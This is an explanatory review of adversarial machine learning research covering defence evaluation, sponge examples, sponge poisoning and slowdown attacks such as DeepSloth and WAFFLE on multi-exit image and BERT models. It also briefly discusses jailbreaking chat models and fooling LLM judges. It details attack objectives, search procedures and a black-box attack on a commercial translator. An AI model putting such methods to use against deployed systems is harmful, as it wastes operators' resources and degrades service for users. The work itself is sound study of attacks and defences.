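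Defense-GAN, which its designers had tested on handwritten digits, did somewhat better, and the attack succeeded 45% of the time. Adversarial examples that made the original classifier highly confident also got past the detector, even though the attacker had ignored it. Only two of the nine defences didn't mask gradients. Both were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't improve on the attacks the defences' designers had already reported.

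### Failures since 2018

Designers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which use full knowledge of the defence. But the attacks they tried were often too weak, and in 2020 Florian Tramèr and co-authors broke many defences tested this way.

Diffusion purification seemed promising for several years. Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025, according to Talluri, that earlier tests had calculated its gradients incorrectly and had often purified each picture only once, although the output varies from run to run. With correct gradients and enough runs, robustness collapsed, even when the system purified a picture several times and took a majority vote. A second team independently confirmed the finding.

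Talluri also describes problems with more established methods. TRADES can mask gradients at some settings. One newer attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, so even the standard AutoAttack scores are upper limits on true robustness. RobustBench tries to avoid the worst errors by accepting only models that give usable gradients, make no random choices and run no search while classifying. These rules exclude the three designs that masked gradients in 2018, but they also exclude many purification defences.

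### Is the field making progress?

In a 2024 talk that Zaremba and colleagues quote, Carlini said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial machine learning in ten years and "got nowhere". Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, argue in *Position* (2025) that the situation has become worse with large language models. They write that even resistance to small perturbations remains largely unsolved, and that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

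An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but with a chat model the tester has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and often leaves this to another language model. That judge makes mistakes, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the harmful answers that the judge also misses. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so the tester also has to measure usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies change their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

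Chat models also have no natural perturbation budget. PGD finds stronger attacks on image classifiers than people can, but people still find the best attacks on chat models, often through role-play or long conversations. A defence that withstands every automated attack may therefore fail against a patient human attacker.

Rando and colleagues consider several objections, including that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true on average, but say that resistance to worst-case attacks has barely improved. They also discuss the view that the field only looks stuck because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They recommend that researchers keep studying narrow, well-defined problems alongside the practical ones, because only the narrow ones allow precise measurement.

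Defenses have made some progress on narrow problems. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 31 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' work, measured with a stronger attack than they had. Adversarial training also helps models that combine pictures and text. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of one such model, LLaVA, on questions about attacked pictures. The ordinary version scored 0%, a version with an adversarially trained image component scored 23%, and one with adversarial training at every stage scored 61%.

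The most robust version's mistakes were also easier to understand. To make it call a football a cube, the attacker had to make the ball look like a cube. The ordinary version gave the same wrong answer when the attacker added patterns that looked like noise and left the ball round. Zaremba and colleagues have also tested longer reasoning as a defence for language models, with mixed results on pictures.

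### What a defence must show

A single successful attack refutes a defence, so its designer has to show that no attack within the stated limits can succeed. Designers can prove this only for certified methods such as randomised smoothing. Researchers come to trust other defences when serious attempts to break them fail. Athalye and colleagues ask designers to state what the attacker knows and may change, and to make a testable claim, such as 90% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full access. A defence can't rely on limiting the attacker's computing time.

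They also list results that suggest masked gradients:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps;
- a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs;
- random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none;
- a much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

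Each of these suggests that the attack isn't working properly. For example, an attacker with no limit on how much it can change a picture could turn any picture into a plain grey square, so if the classifier still gets some pictures right, the attack is faulty. Passing all five checks is necessary but doesn't rule out masking.

The designer should then build an adaptive attack after finalising every detail of the defence, and build a new one if the defence changes. If there are several attacks, the score should count only inputs that the model classifies correctly under all of them. Suppose one attack fools the model on half the test pictures and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both reduces it to zero. Bunzel adds that designers should report how accurate the same network would be without the defence, so that a buyer can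 see how much accuracy the defence takes away.

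## What is a sponge example, and is it an adversarial example?

A sponge example is an input built to make a model use as much energy or time as possible. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues found some that made a translation model use about 31 times as much energy as ordinary text of the same length, but their most effective images raised an image classifier's energy use by only about 3%. The methods used to find these inputs came from research on adversarial examples. By the usual definition, though, sponge examples aren't adversarial examples, because they aren't slightly altered copies of ordinary inputs and they don't need to make the model answer wrongly.

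### The energy gap

Engineers usually plan for the average input. Cloud services, for example, can charge per query because they know roughly how much energy an average query takes. Shumailov and colleagues call the difference between the average and highest energy use the energy gap. They compare only inputs with the same number of characters or pixels and with every value in its normal range, so an attacker can't widen the gap just by sending a longer text.

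The energy a chip uses on one input is

E = (P_static + α · C · V² · f) × t

where P_static is the power the chip draws when idle, α is the share of its circuits that are active, C is their capacitance, V is the voltage, f is the clock frequency and t is the running time. Someone who only supplies inputs can't set the voltage or the frequency, but can raise α or t. Sponge examples for text mainly lengthen t, and those for pictures mainly raise α. Sustained attacks also heat the hardware. Several times, the experiments pushed a graphics card past the temperature at which it slows itself down, and sometimes they crashed its drivers.

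An input can make a model use a lot of resources without making it use the most possible. Gu and colleagues keep the term "worst case" for a proven maximum, and note that most studies of attacks on running cost have only found inputs that use a lot of resources.

### More tokens in and out

A tokeniser splits text into fragments, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Common words and word parts need few tokens, while unusual strings need more. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "athazagoraphobia", a 16-letter word that a typing error turns from four tokens into seven. They also give a string of the same length that alternates letters with slashes and becomes 16 tokens, one for each character.

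A translation model runs once for each token it writes, and each run uses the input tokens and all the output so far. The total work therefore grows roughly with the number of input tokens multiplied by the number of output tokens. If an attacker quadruples the number of input tokens without changing the number of characters in the input, and makes the output seven times as long, the model does about 28 times as much work.

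### Fewer zeros to skip

The second cause is hardware that skips multiplications by zero. Most of the zeros come from ReLU units. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier measurements in which an average of 44% of a network's operations involved a zero. One accelerator design that skips these operations roughly halved the energy that several image networks used.

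Zeros also compress well, which reduces traffic to and from memory. Reducing this traffic matters more than reducing arithmetic. In the chip simulator that Shumailov and colleagues wrote, fetching one value from main memory takes 1,950 picojoules, while one multiplication takes 3.7. An input that raises the activation density, the share of units' output values that are nonzero, cancels part of both savings.

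An attacker gains nothing from this on hardware that doesn't skip zeros. Gu and colleagues note that the standard software for graphics cards generally doesn't. Sources disagree about whether specialized chips do. Shumailov and colleagues write that real hardware now uses these techniques, but te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *The SkipSponge Attack*, write that nobody has built the zero-skipping accelerators they list and that the designers tested them only in simulation. Some software for ordinary processors also exploits zeros. An attacker also had almost nothing to gain when te Lintelo and colleagues replaced ReLU with a version that lets small negative values through, because the network was already doing nearly all the computation it could.

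### How the search works

Shumailov and colleagues mostly used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient:

1. Start with a pool of random inputs, typically 1,000 of them.
2. Score each input by its cost.
3. Keep the most expensive 10% as parents.
4. Combine pairs of parents. For text, join the left part of one to the right part of the other, sometimes swapping the two parts. For pictures, take some pixels from each parent at random.
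5. Change a few words or pixels in the results at random, and return to step 2.

A black-box attacker scores each input by the time or energy it takes to process. Energy was the steadier measure, since timings depend on the current state of the hardware. A white-box attacker can instead estimate how many operations the network will need. Most inputs stopped improving within 100 rounds.

Adding random noise to every pixel of a picture undid the progress of earlier rounds, because random noise produces unusually few nonzero values. Changing only 1% of the pixels worked better, as did keeping pictures from at least 20 classes in the pool.

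For pictures, a white-box attacker can also follow a gradient. The second method looks for the input x that solves

maximise Σₗ ‖aₗ(x)‖₂

where aₗ(x) is the list of activations in layer l. It uses L-BFGS, the same optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used to find the first adversarial examples for deep networks. This objective doesn't work directly on text, because words can't change by small amounts.

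Cinà and colleagues object that this objective increases the size of the activations rather than the number that are nonzero. In a layer with two units, activations of 3 and 0 have a norm of 3, while activations of 1 and 1 have a norm of 1.41. The first pair scores higher, even though it lets the chip skip a zero and the second doesn't. The objection is sound, but increasing activations also turns some zeros into positive values, and the gradient attack was often the better of the two on images.

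### Results on text

The table shows how much energy a graphics card used on each kind of input, as a multiple of the energy it used on ordinary text. The first four rows cover translation models, named after the year of the contest whose data they used, with inputs of length 15. The last three rows cover RoBERTa, a language model that classifies text, with inputs of length 50.

| Task | Random strings | White-box sponge examples | Sponge examples from another model |
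|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2016 | 1.55× | 27.84× | (source model) |
| English to French, 2014 | 2.72× | 4.32× | 2.81× |
| English to German, 2018 | 1.36× | 30.81× | 1.75× |
| English to Russian, 2019 | 2.76× | 26.43× | 2.68× |
| RoBERTa, judging grammar | 1.86× | 2.06× | not reported |
| RoBERTa, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 1.95× | 2.16× | not reported |
| RoBERTa, working out what a pronoun refers to | 13.50× | 26.64× | not reported |

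Searching made a large difference on three of the four translators. A random string makes the tokeniser inefficient, but the search also found inputs that made the model write very long outputs. On the 2016 English-to-German model, running time also rose by a factor of 24.

RoBERTa doesn't produce a translation, so an attacker can lengthen only the input. On the first two RoBERTa tasks, sponge examples raised energy use by a factor of 1.1 to 2.2, depending on the input's length, and random strings raised it nearly as much. The pronoun task is an exception, but random strings account for a large part of the increase there too.

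The last column shows the results for a "blind" attacker. Shumailov and colleagues made sponge examples for the 2016 English-to-German model and gave them to the other three translators. These inputs raised energy use by a factor of 40.94 on the source model, but only by factors of 1.75 to 2.81 on the others, which is hardly more than random strings achieved. The comparison is rough because the last column comes from a separate run with its own ordinary sentences, but it suggests that the inputs raised energy use on the other models mostly because odd strings take more energy to process. The part of the attack that makes a model write at length seems to be specific to that model.

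Sponge examples transferred much better between kinds of hardware. The inputs that raised energy use 40.94-fold on a graphics card also raised it 33.61-fold on an ordinary processor and 35.62-fold on the simulated chip. An attacker who can time a model on one machine can therefore expect the same inputs to raise that model's energy use on other machines.

### The attack on Azure

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, knowing nothing about the model behind it. They limited inputs to 50 characters, although the service accepted up to 10,000, and ran the genetic algorithm four times with a pool of 500, scoring inputs only by response time. All four runs found inputs that took much longer than ordinary text, up to 6 seconds compared with an average of 1 millisecond. Some 50-character inputs produced translations thousands of characters long, and Azure gave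 these translations confidence scores above 0.9.

Azure's translator was a commercial service, so this result is the strongest evidence that sponge examples are a practical threat. The factor of 6,000 is less certain than the 6 seconds because it depends on a surprisingly quick baseline of 1 millisecond. The fastest translator in the laboratory tests took about 50 milliseconds on ordinary text. The researchers suspected that Azure was reusing stored answers to earlier queries, which would make the baseline too low if it sped up some of the ordinary sentences. They could not measure Azure's energy use. The experiments took about 200,000 queries, and the researchers reported the problem to Microsoft, which helped them add sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

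Later attacks on newer text generators also aim for long outputs, and an enforced limit on output length would reduce the damage.

### The dispute over pictures

Image classifiers usually crop or rescale every picture to a fixed size, so an attacker can't lengthen the input as they could with text. They can only reduce the number of zero activations, which the simulated chip skips to save energy. The attacks raised the chip's energy use by at most about 3% over the average for ordinary photographs. With ResNet-18, for example, the gradient attack added 3.1% and the genetic algorithm only 0.1%.

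The attacks had little room to increase energy use. On ordinary photographs, ResNet-18 already used 87% of the energy it would have needed on a chip that skips no operations, so an input that removed all the skipping could add only about 15%. DenseNet-161 used 71%, which leaves room for an increase of about 41%, but the best attack added just 2.2%. On real graphics cards, the differences were too small to measure reliably for single pictures, because the cards keep changing speed as they heat up and cool down.

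Later researchers disagree about whether these results can be reproduced. Te Lintelo and colleagues left sponge examples out of their comparison of attacks. In one version of their paper, they say the code wasn't public, although Shumailov and colleagues write that they released it. In another, te Lintelo and colleagues say they failed to reproduce the attack but give no details. Their figure of at most about 3% added by sponge examples for pictures comes from the original work, not a new measurement.

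Müller and Quiring (2024) had more success in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*. They wrote their own versions of both image attacks and tested them on the same seven networks. On average, the density after the ReLU layers differed from the original results by 0.038 for the genetic algorithm and 0.023 for the gradient attack. This is good evidence that the image attacks have the effect their inventors described, at least on the activations.

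Müller and Quiring also found that the attack hardly needs a search. The pictures that both methods produced had large areas of nearly uniform colour, and so did the ordinary photographs with the highest density. The explanation lies in three steps that image networks repeat many times. A convolution looks for small patterns and gives outputs near zero where it finds none. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts each output z:

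bn(z) = γ(z − μ)/s + β

Here μ and s are the average and the spread that the network saw in training, and γ and β are learned numbers. ReLU finally sets negative results to zero. If γ is positive, an output therefore survives when

z > μ − βs/γ

In common networks, this threshold is more often slightly below zero than above it. Suppose it is −0.1. If a flat picture's outputs all lie between −0.05 and 0.05, they all pass, so every value is nonzero. Only 52.5% of a detailed photograph's outputs pass if they are spread evenly between −2 and 2.

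Müller and Quiring used this to design two much simpler attacks. One picks the densest pictures from a set of ordinary photographs. The other generates nearly uniform pictures, with just enough random variation to make each one different. The table shows the share of nonzero values after the ReLU layers.

| Pictures | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.6% |
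| Ordinary photographs | 59.2% | 51.7% | 47.8% |
| Genetic algorithm | 66.8% | 59.3% | 55.1% |
| Gradient attack | 67.2% | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Densest ordinary photographs | 68.0% | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| Nearly uniform pictures | 71.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% |

Nearly uniform pictures produced higher density than both searches on the first two networks and slightly lower density on DenseNet-201. However, Müller and Quiring measured density, not energy. In the original experiment on ResNet-18, raising the density by nine percentage points increased energy use by 3.1%, so the 12 points gained with uniform pictures would probably add about 4%. The attack on pictures is thus easy to reproduce, and uniform pictures are an even easier substitute, but neither adds much to the victim's energy use.

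### Which parts of the definition fit?

The sponge examples of 2020 don't have to meet any of the three conditions in the formal definition of an adversarial example. The search starts from random inputs, so there is no original to stay close to and no original label to preserve. The search fixes only the size of the input. Neither search method includes a term for the model's prediction, so the prediction may be right, wrong or meaningless.

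OpenAI's broader definition, an input designed to make the model "make a mistake", doesn't quite fit sponge examples either. A translation model that takes six seconds to process a string of nonsense has wasted energy, but its output is hard to call a mistake because the string has no clear correct translation.

Shumailov and colleagues did take their way of searching from the earlier field. They looked for the worst input instead of testing typical ones, distinguished attackers by what they know, and checked whether an attack on one model transfers to another. They also borrowed interval bound propagation from work on provable defences. It calculates the range of values that each unit could take across all permitted inputs. They used it to find units that can never be active, which gave them an upper limit on density, such as 98.1% for ResNet-18.

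Sponge examples have a second predecessor in ordinary computer security. Gu and colleagues compare attacks on a model's running cost to inputs that force a program to do an unusual amount of work, for example by making many entries collide in the same slot of a lookup table. Attackers can use such inputs to overwhelm a service with a few requests that require heavy computation, instead of a flood of simple ones.

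Later papers often describe the 2020 inputs as more like adversarial examples than they were. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) says that sponge examples preserve the model's predicted class, but the 2020 inputs never had to. Te Lintelo and colleagues call them maliciously perturbed images, and Cinà and colleagues describe finding the best perturbation for each test sample. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) is more accurate because it describes only crafting an input that maximises the victim model's energy consumption.

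The difference affects how easily someone could notice an attack. A person can tell that a string of letters and slashes or a blank grey picture is odd. Many later attacks on running cost, including some on multi-exit networks, are harder to spot because they change a normal input only slightly and keep its label. These fit the structure of an adversarial example, with a high running cost in place of the wrong label. The dense photographs that Müller and Quiring picked out are also hard to spot, because nobody has altered them. They are the running-cost version of the "test set attack" that Gilmer and colleagues described.

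### Spiking networks

Raptis and Stratigopoulos built a cost attack that does start from real inputs and tries to keep the prediction. Their targets were spiking neural networks, whose units stay silent most of the time and occasionally send a pulse, or spike. On chips designed for these networks, a unit that doesn't spike uses almost no energy. The cost of an input is therefore close to

energy = e × Σₙ (spikes from unit n) × (connections leaving unit n)

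where e is the energy for one spike to cross one connection. For Intel's Loihi chip, e is 23.6 picojoules. This makes the number of spikes matter much more than the number of zeros does in an ordinary image network, where much of the work is the same for every picture.

The inputs come from event cameras and similar sensors, which record only changes, as a grid of zeros and ones over time. An attacker can't change a value slightly, so the size of the attack is the number of entries flipped. The researchers attacked three networks, trained to recognise handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. They used gradients to design a separate attack for each recording, which increased the work by 1.5 to 2.6 times. The predicted class stayed the same for at least 98% of recordings. The attack was also meant to leave the time to a decision roughly unchanged, so that the user would notice only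 that the battery ran down too fast.

An attacker would have to run that search for every new recording, which may be too slow for a live sensor. Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore also computed one fixed pattern of flips for each network, which took about a minute, and applied it to every recording. This increased the work by a factor of 1.09 to 1.24. They consider this weaker attack more realistic because a fixed light in the camera's view or a tampered sensor driver could produce such a pattern.

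The energy figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying the counted operations by the published energy per operation for the Loihi chip, and were not measured on a chip. The attacks added an estimated 14 microjoules to 13.24 millijoules per input. The proportional increases are far above the 3% for ordinary image networks, but a real device also spends energy on its sensor, memory and other parts, so the attacks would increase its battery drain by a smaller factor.

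### Sponge poisoning

An attacker who controls a model's training doesn't need to alter any inputs. In sponge poisoning, introduced by Cinà and colleagues, the attacker trains the model to be expensive on every input while still giving correct answers. A company that pays an outside firm to train its model might check the accuracy and notice nothing wrong. The attacker chooses the weights w by solving

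minimise Σ L(x, y, w) − λ Σ E(x, w)

The first sum is the ordinary loss over all the training data. The second covers a small share of the data, such as 5%, and λ sets how much the attacker prioritizes extra computation. E estimates the number of nonzero activations by summing a²/(a² + σ) over every activation a, where σ is a tiny constant. Each term is zero when a is zero and close to 1 otherwise, so the sum avoids the problem that Cinà and colleagues found with the norm.

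When te Lintelo and colleagues tested sponge poisoning on the simulated chip, it raised the energy measure by 0.1% to 38.6%. For VGG16, an image network trained on CIFAR-10, the measure rose by 32.6% while accuracy fell only from 91% to 89%. The largest increase came with a drop in accuracy from 55% to 44%, which a buyer would probably notice. For image generators, the increase was at most 1.5%.

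SkipSponge, an attack by te Lintelo and colleagues, changes a model after training. It raises selected biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, so that more values stay above zero, and it undoes any change that lowers accuracy too much. It needs at most 1% of the data and raised energy use by 1.4% to 13.1% across the models tested. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) uses the poisoning objective on models that interpret sensor data. Te Lintelo and colleagues also cite a study in which poisoning made models on low-end phones 13% slower on average and drained the battery 15% faster.

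## What happens when accuracy attacks and cost attacks hit the same model?

Multi-exit image networks save computation by stopping early when they are confident. An accuracy attack tends to produce a confident wrong answer, so it usually leaves the network as fast as it was or makes it faster. A cost attack with the same perturbation budget removes that confidence and can eliminate nearly all of the savings. Results for language models are less clear-cut, because a standard accuracy attack also slowed most of the models that researchers tested.

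### How a multi-exit network saves work

A multi-exit network has small classifiers, called exits, attached to its intermediate layers. Each exit turns its layer's output into a probability for every class. If the exit's confidence is high enough, the network returns the most probable class and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it continues to the next exit. At the last exit, the network returns the most probable class whatever the confidence.

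Some networks measure confidence by the highest probability. Others use the entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With ten classes, the entropy is about 0.08 if one class has 99% and the other nine split the rest equally, and 2.3 if every class has 10%.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, attacked four multi-exit networks. They added exits to three ordinary image networks, with 14 each for VGG-16 and MobileNet and 27 for ResNet-56. The fourth network, MSDNet, has six exits and was designed to stop early. In their main setting, they chose the confidence thresholds that saved the most computation while losing at most 5% of the network's best accuracy.

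They also introduced the efficacy score. Let G(c) be the share of test pictures that the network has finished with by the time it has spent a fraction c of its full cost. Efficacy is the area under this curve:

efficacy = ∫₀¹ G(c) dc = 1 − (average fraction of the full cost)

A network that never stops early scores 0, and one that always stops almost immediately scores close to 1. Hong and colleagues estimate the area by joining measured points with straight lines, so costs calculated from their scores are only approximate.

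### A worked example

Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten classes and has exits at 20%, 50% and 100% of its full cost. It stops as soon as one class reaches a probability of 0.9. If 60% of ordinary pictures stop at the first exit, 30% at the second and 10% at the last, the average cost is

0.6 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 37%

and the efficacy is 0.63.

An accuracy attack that gives a wrong class a probability of 99% at the first exit makes the network stop there, after 20% of the full computation. If the attack does this to every picture, efficacy rises to 0.8, and the network is always wrong but uses about half as much computation as before.

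A cost attack instead flattens the class probabilities to 0.1 each at both early exits. This is well below the 0.9 needed to exit early, so the network runs to the end and does all of its computation. If this happens with every picture, efficacy falls to 0.

### From PGD to DeepSloth

Hong and colleagues named their cost attack DeepSloth. It is PGD with a different loss. For a network with a single output F, ordinary PGD updates the perturbation δ by

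δᵗ⁺¹ = Π(δᵗ + α · sign(∇ L(F(x + δᵗ), y)))

where y is the correct label, α is the step size and Π returns δ to within the budget. DeepSloth replaces the correct label with the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the m classes a probability of 1/m. It also adds up the loss over the early exits F₁, F₂ and so on:

δᵗ⁺¹ = Π(δᵗ − α · sign(∇ Σᵢ L(Fᵢ(x + δᵗ), u)))

The minus sign lowers this loss, which moves the predictions closer to u. The paper prints a plus sign, which doesn't fit its stated aim; *Energy-Latency Attacks* writes the problem as a minimisation. The step, the projection and the budget are the same as before. In effect, DeepSloth is a targeted attack whose target is the uniform distribution u instead of a particular label.

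The loss against u is the cross-entropy −(1/m) Σₖ log pₖ. The table shows both losses for three possible predictions at an exit with ten classes.

| Prediction at the exit | Loss that PGD raises | Loss that DeepSloth lowers | Does the network stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on the correct class | 0.01 | 6.1 | Yes |
| 10% on every class | 2.3 | 2.3 | No |
| 99% on one wrong class | 6.8 | 6.1 | Yes |

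PGD increases the model's loss by turning a confident right answer into an uncertain one, which keeps the network running. But it increases the loss further by making the answer confidently wrong, and then the network stops early again. DeepSloth's objective is best met when the network is uncertain, so the attack doesn't push it on to a confident wrong answer. Its loss is the same for a confident right answer as for a confident wrong one.

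### Results on CIFAR-10

Hong and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same networks, with an L∞ budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. The accuracy attacks included 20-step PGD, two versions of PGD that take all of a multi-exit network's exits into account, and a universal perturbation. Each cell gives efficacy, then accuracy.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-56 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77, 89% | 0.52, 87% | 0.83, 87% |
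| PGD | 0.79, 29% | 0.55, 12% | 0.85, 14% |
| PGD on all exits, "average" version | 0.85, 10% | 0.82, 1% | 0.93, 3% |
| PGD on all exits, "max" version | 0.81, 27% | 0.70, 6% | 0.89, 12% |
| Universal accuracy attack | 0.71, 68% | 0.55, 44% | 0.77, 60% |
| DeepSloth | 0.01, 13% | 0.00, 19% | 0.01, 12% |
| DeepSloth, one pattern per class | 0.47, 35% | 0.23, 33% | 0.60, 30% |
| DeepSloth, one pattern for all pictures | 0.62, 65% | 0.35, 63% | 0.73, 61% |

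The accuracy attacks raised efficacy in ten of the twelve cases and lowered it by only 0.06 in the other two, both of which used universal perturbations. The largest rise was on ResNet-56, where the "average" version of PGD cut accuracy to 1% and raised efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82. By the formula above, the network's average running cost fell from about 48% of the full amount to about 18%. To slow a network down, an attacker therefore has to aim for low confidence as well as attack all the exits.

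DeepSloth cut VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01, which raised the average computation from about 23% of the full amount to about 99%. It also cut MSDNet's efficacy from 0.89 to 0.06. Looser thresholds, which let the networks stop more readily but lose up to 15% of their accuracy, didn't help much. With them, VGG-16's efficacy still fell from 0.89 to 0.04. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the attack reduced every network's efficacy to 0.06 or less.

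The choice of norm mattered more. Under DeepSloth with an L2 budget of 0.35, VGG-16 had an efficacy of 0.22 and an accuracy of 60%. With an L1 budget of 8, its efficacy was 0.12 and its accuracy was 36%. Budgets in different norms aren't directly comparable, but Hong and colleagues suggest that the L2 and L1 versions of the attack are also harder to optimise.

Plots of VGG-16's internal values for pictures of dogs, made at three depths, hint at how the attacks differ inside the network. At an early block, DeepSloth seemed to disturb the values slightly more than PGD did. By the middle of the network, the PGD pictures had moved much further from the originals than the DeepSloth pictures had. This fits the explanation that PGD builds up evidence for a wrong class while DeepSloth only weakens the evidence for the right one. The plots squeeze many dimensions into two, though, so they are only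 suggestive.

### Slow and right, or slow and wrong

DeepSloth cut VGG-16's accuracy from 89% to 13%, even though its loss doesn't target misclassification. When all the classes have nearly the same probability, tiny differences decide which one ranks first, so the label is close to a random guess. The last exit also depends on the layers the attack has disturbed.

An attacker can control the model's answer separately from its running cost. The label is whichever class ranks first, but the network stops early only if that class's probability is high enough. If the correct class has 19% and the other nine have 9% each, the answer is right but the network doesn't stop early. Hong and colleagues therefore replaced the uniform target with a slightly uneven one. Favouring the correct label gave 81% accuracy with an efficacy of 0.02, while favouring a wrong label gave 4% accuracy with an efficacy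 of 0.01.

These variants are the best evidence that causing wrong answers and slowing the model are separate goals. On the same network and with the same budget, an attacker could cause almost the maximum slowdown and choose whether the answers were mostly right or almost all wrong. Even the variant that kept most answers right lowered accuracy to 81%, eight percentage points below the accuracy without an attack, and both variants used 75 steps instead of 30. The attacker also can't slow the network while making it very confident at an early exit, because that confidence would end the computation.

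### Reused patterns and unfamiliar networks

DeepSloth is much weaker when the attacker can't design a perturbation for each picture. A single pattern for all pictures, computed from only 250 training pictures, lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.62, whereas perturbations designed for each picture lowered it to 0.01. The single pattern still had more effect than random noise, which lowered efficacy by at most about 3%. Using one pattern per class worked better than using one for all pictures. The reused patterns often reduced accuracy more than speed. On MSDNet, one pattern per class cut accuracy from 85% to 32% but efficacy only from 0.89 to 0.82.

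Attacks transferred from one model to another gave similar results. Pictures made to slow MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63. Pictures made for VGG-16 lowered MSDNet's efficacy only from 0.89 to 0.87, although its accuracy fell from 85% to 73%. An attacker who had VGG-16's design but only part of its training data could lower its efficacy to between 0.43 and 0.66. An attacker who used a different dataset, CIFAR-100, still lowered it to 0.63.

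The attack even had some effect on SkipNet, which has no exits, though it reduced accuracy much more than it increased computation. SkipNet has gates that use the output of one block of layers to determine whether the next block runs. It normally saves about 50% of the computation of a comparable network. On pictures made to slow MSDNet, it saved only about 32%, and its accuracy fell from about 94% to 37%.

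Haque, Chauhan and colleagues (2020), in *ILFO*, had already attacked networks that switch off parts of themselves in this way. Since the number of operations has no useful gradient, ILFO uses the network's intermediate outputs as a stand-in for its energy use. It searches for a small perturbation that brings these outputs close to the state in which every block runs:

minimise ‖δ‖ + λ Σₗ distance(aₗ, aₗ*)

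Here aₗ is the intermediate output at layer l, aₗ* is the state the attacker wants, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to adding work relative to keeping the perturbation small. Haque and colleagues restored up to 100% of the operations the networks had saved. According to *GradAuto*, a later attack on the same kind of network, ILFO restored more than 84% of the computation SkipNet had saved on CIFAR-10. GradAuto uses a simpler loss, max(τ − G, 0), where G is the gate's score and τ is its threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the score is 0.3, the loss is 0.2. The loss falls to zero when the score reaches the threshold and the block runs.

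### What "1.5 to 5 times" means

Hong and colleagues also tested a network split between a small device and the cloud. The device runs MSDNet up to the first exit and sends a picture to the cloud only if that exit isn't confident. Each round trip takes about 11 milliseconds. DeepSloth raised the share of pictures sent from 5% to 96% on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 99.97% on Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset | Usual average delay | Delay under attack | Increase over the usual delay | Added delay per millisecond of the attacker's time |
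|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 ms | about 11 ms | about 22 times | about 5 ms |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.4 ms | about 11 ms | about 1.5 times | about 2 ms |

The paper's abstract says that the attack "amplifies the latency by 1.5–5×". As Gu and colleagues point out, this figure is the added delay divided by the roughly 2 milliseconds that the attacker spends on each picture, rather than by the usual delay. That ratio helps an attacker judge whether the attack is worth the effort. The device's owner wants to know how much slower the service has become, and on CIFAR-10 the slowdown is much worse than five times.

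That second ratio is favourable here mainly because sending a picture to the cloud is slow. Without the network delay, DeepSloth uses far more computation than it adds for the victim. It runs the model forwards and backwards 30 times to make the victim run it forwards once, and the victim would have done part of that work anyway.

### Multi-exit language models

Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023), in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, repeated the comparison with text. They tested three ways of adding exits to BERT or ALBERT, two related language models with 12 layers:

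- DeeBERT stops when an exit's entropy is low enough;
- PABEE stops when enough exits in a row give the same answer, six in these tests;
- PastFuture combines the answers of the exits so far with an estimate of what later exits would answer.

The WAFFLE attack keeps TextFooler's search through synonyms but changes the score to measure how close each exit's probabilities are to uniform. With two classes, an exit split 50–50 scores 1, one that gives a class 90% scores 0.2, and a certain one scores 0. The search stops once the exits' combined score passes a chosen threshold. Unlike TextFooler, which reports a failure if the label never changes, WAFFLE keeps its altered text even if the score never passes the threshold, because a partial slowdown is still useful.

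The table shows some of the results, again with efficacy first and accuracy second.

| Model and task | No attack | TextFooler | WAFFLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT, matching questions | 0.36, 92% | 0.40, 67% | 0.22, 69% |
| DeeBERT, matching answers to questions | 0.35, 88% | 0.33, 78% | 0.10, 62% |
| DeeBERT, judging grammar | 0.34, 79% | 0.20, 57% | 0.13, 70% |
| PABEE, film reviews | 0.37, 93% | 0.26, 22% | 0.08, 50% |
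| PABEE, matching answers to questions | 0.31, 91% | 0.18, 33% | 0.06, 51% |
| PastFuture, matching answers to questions | 0.50, 92% | 0.19, 52% | 0.07, 58% |

Coalson and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and task, and the cost attack WAFFLE lowered efficacy more than the accuracy attack TextFooler in all of them. The average reduction was about 70% for WAFFLE and 28% for TextFooler. TextFooler usually reduced accuracy more, except in two cases, both on DeeBERT. In one of these, the model had to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and WAFFLE caused more wrong answers than TextFooler.

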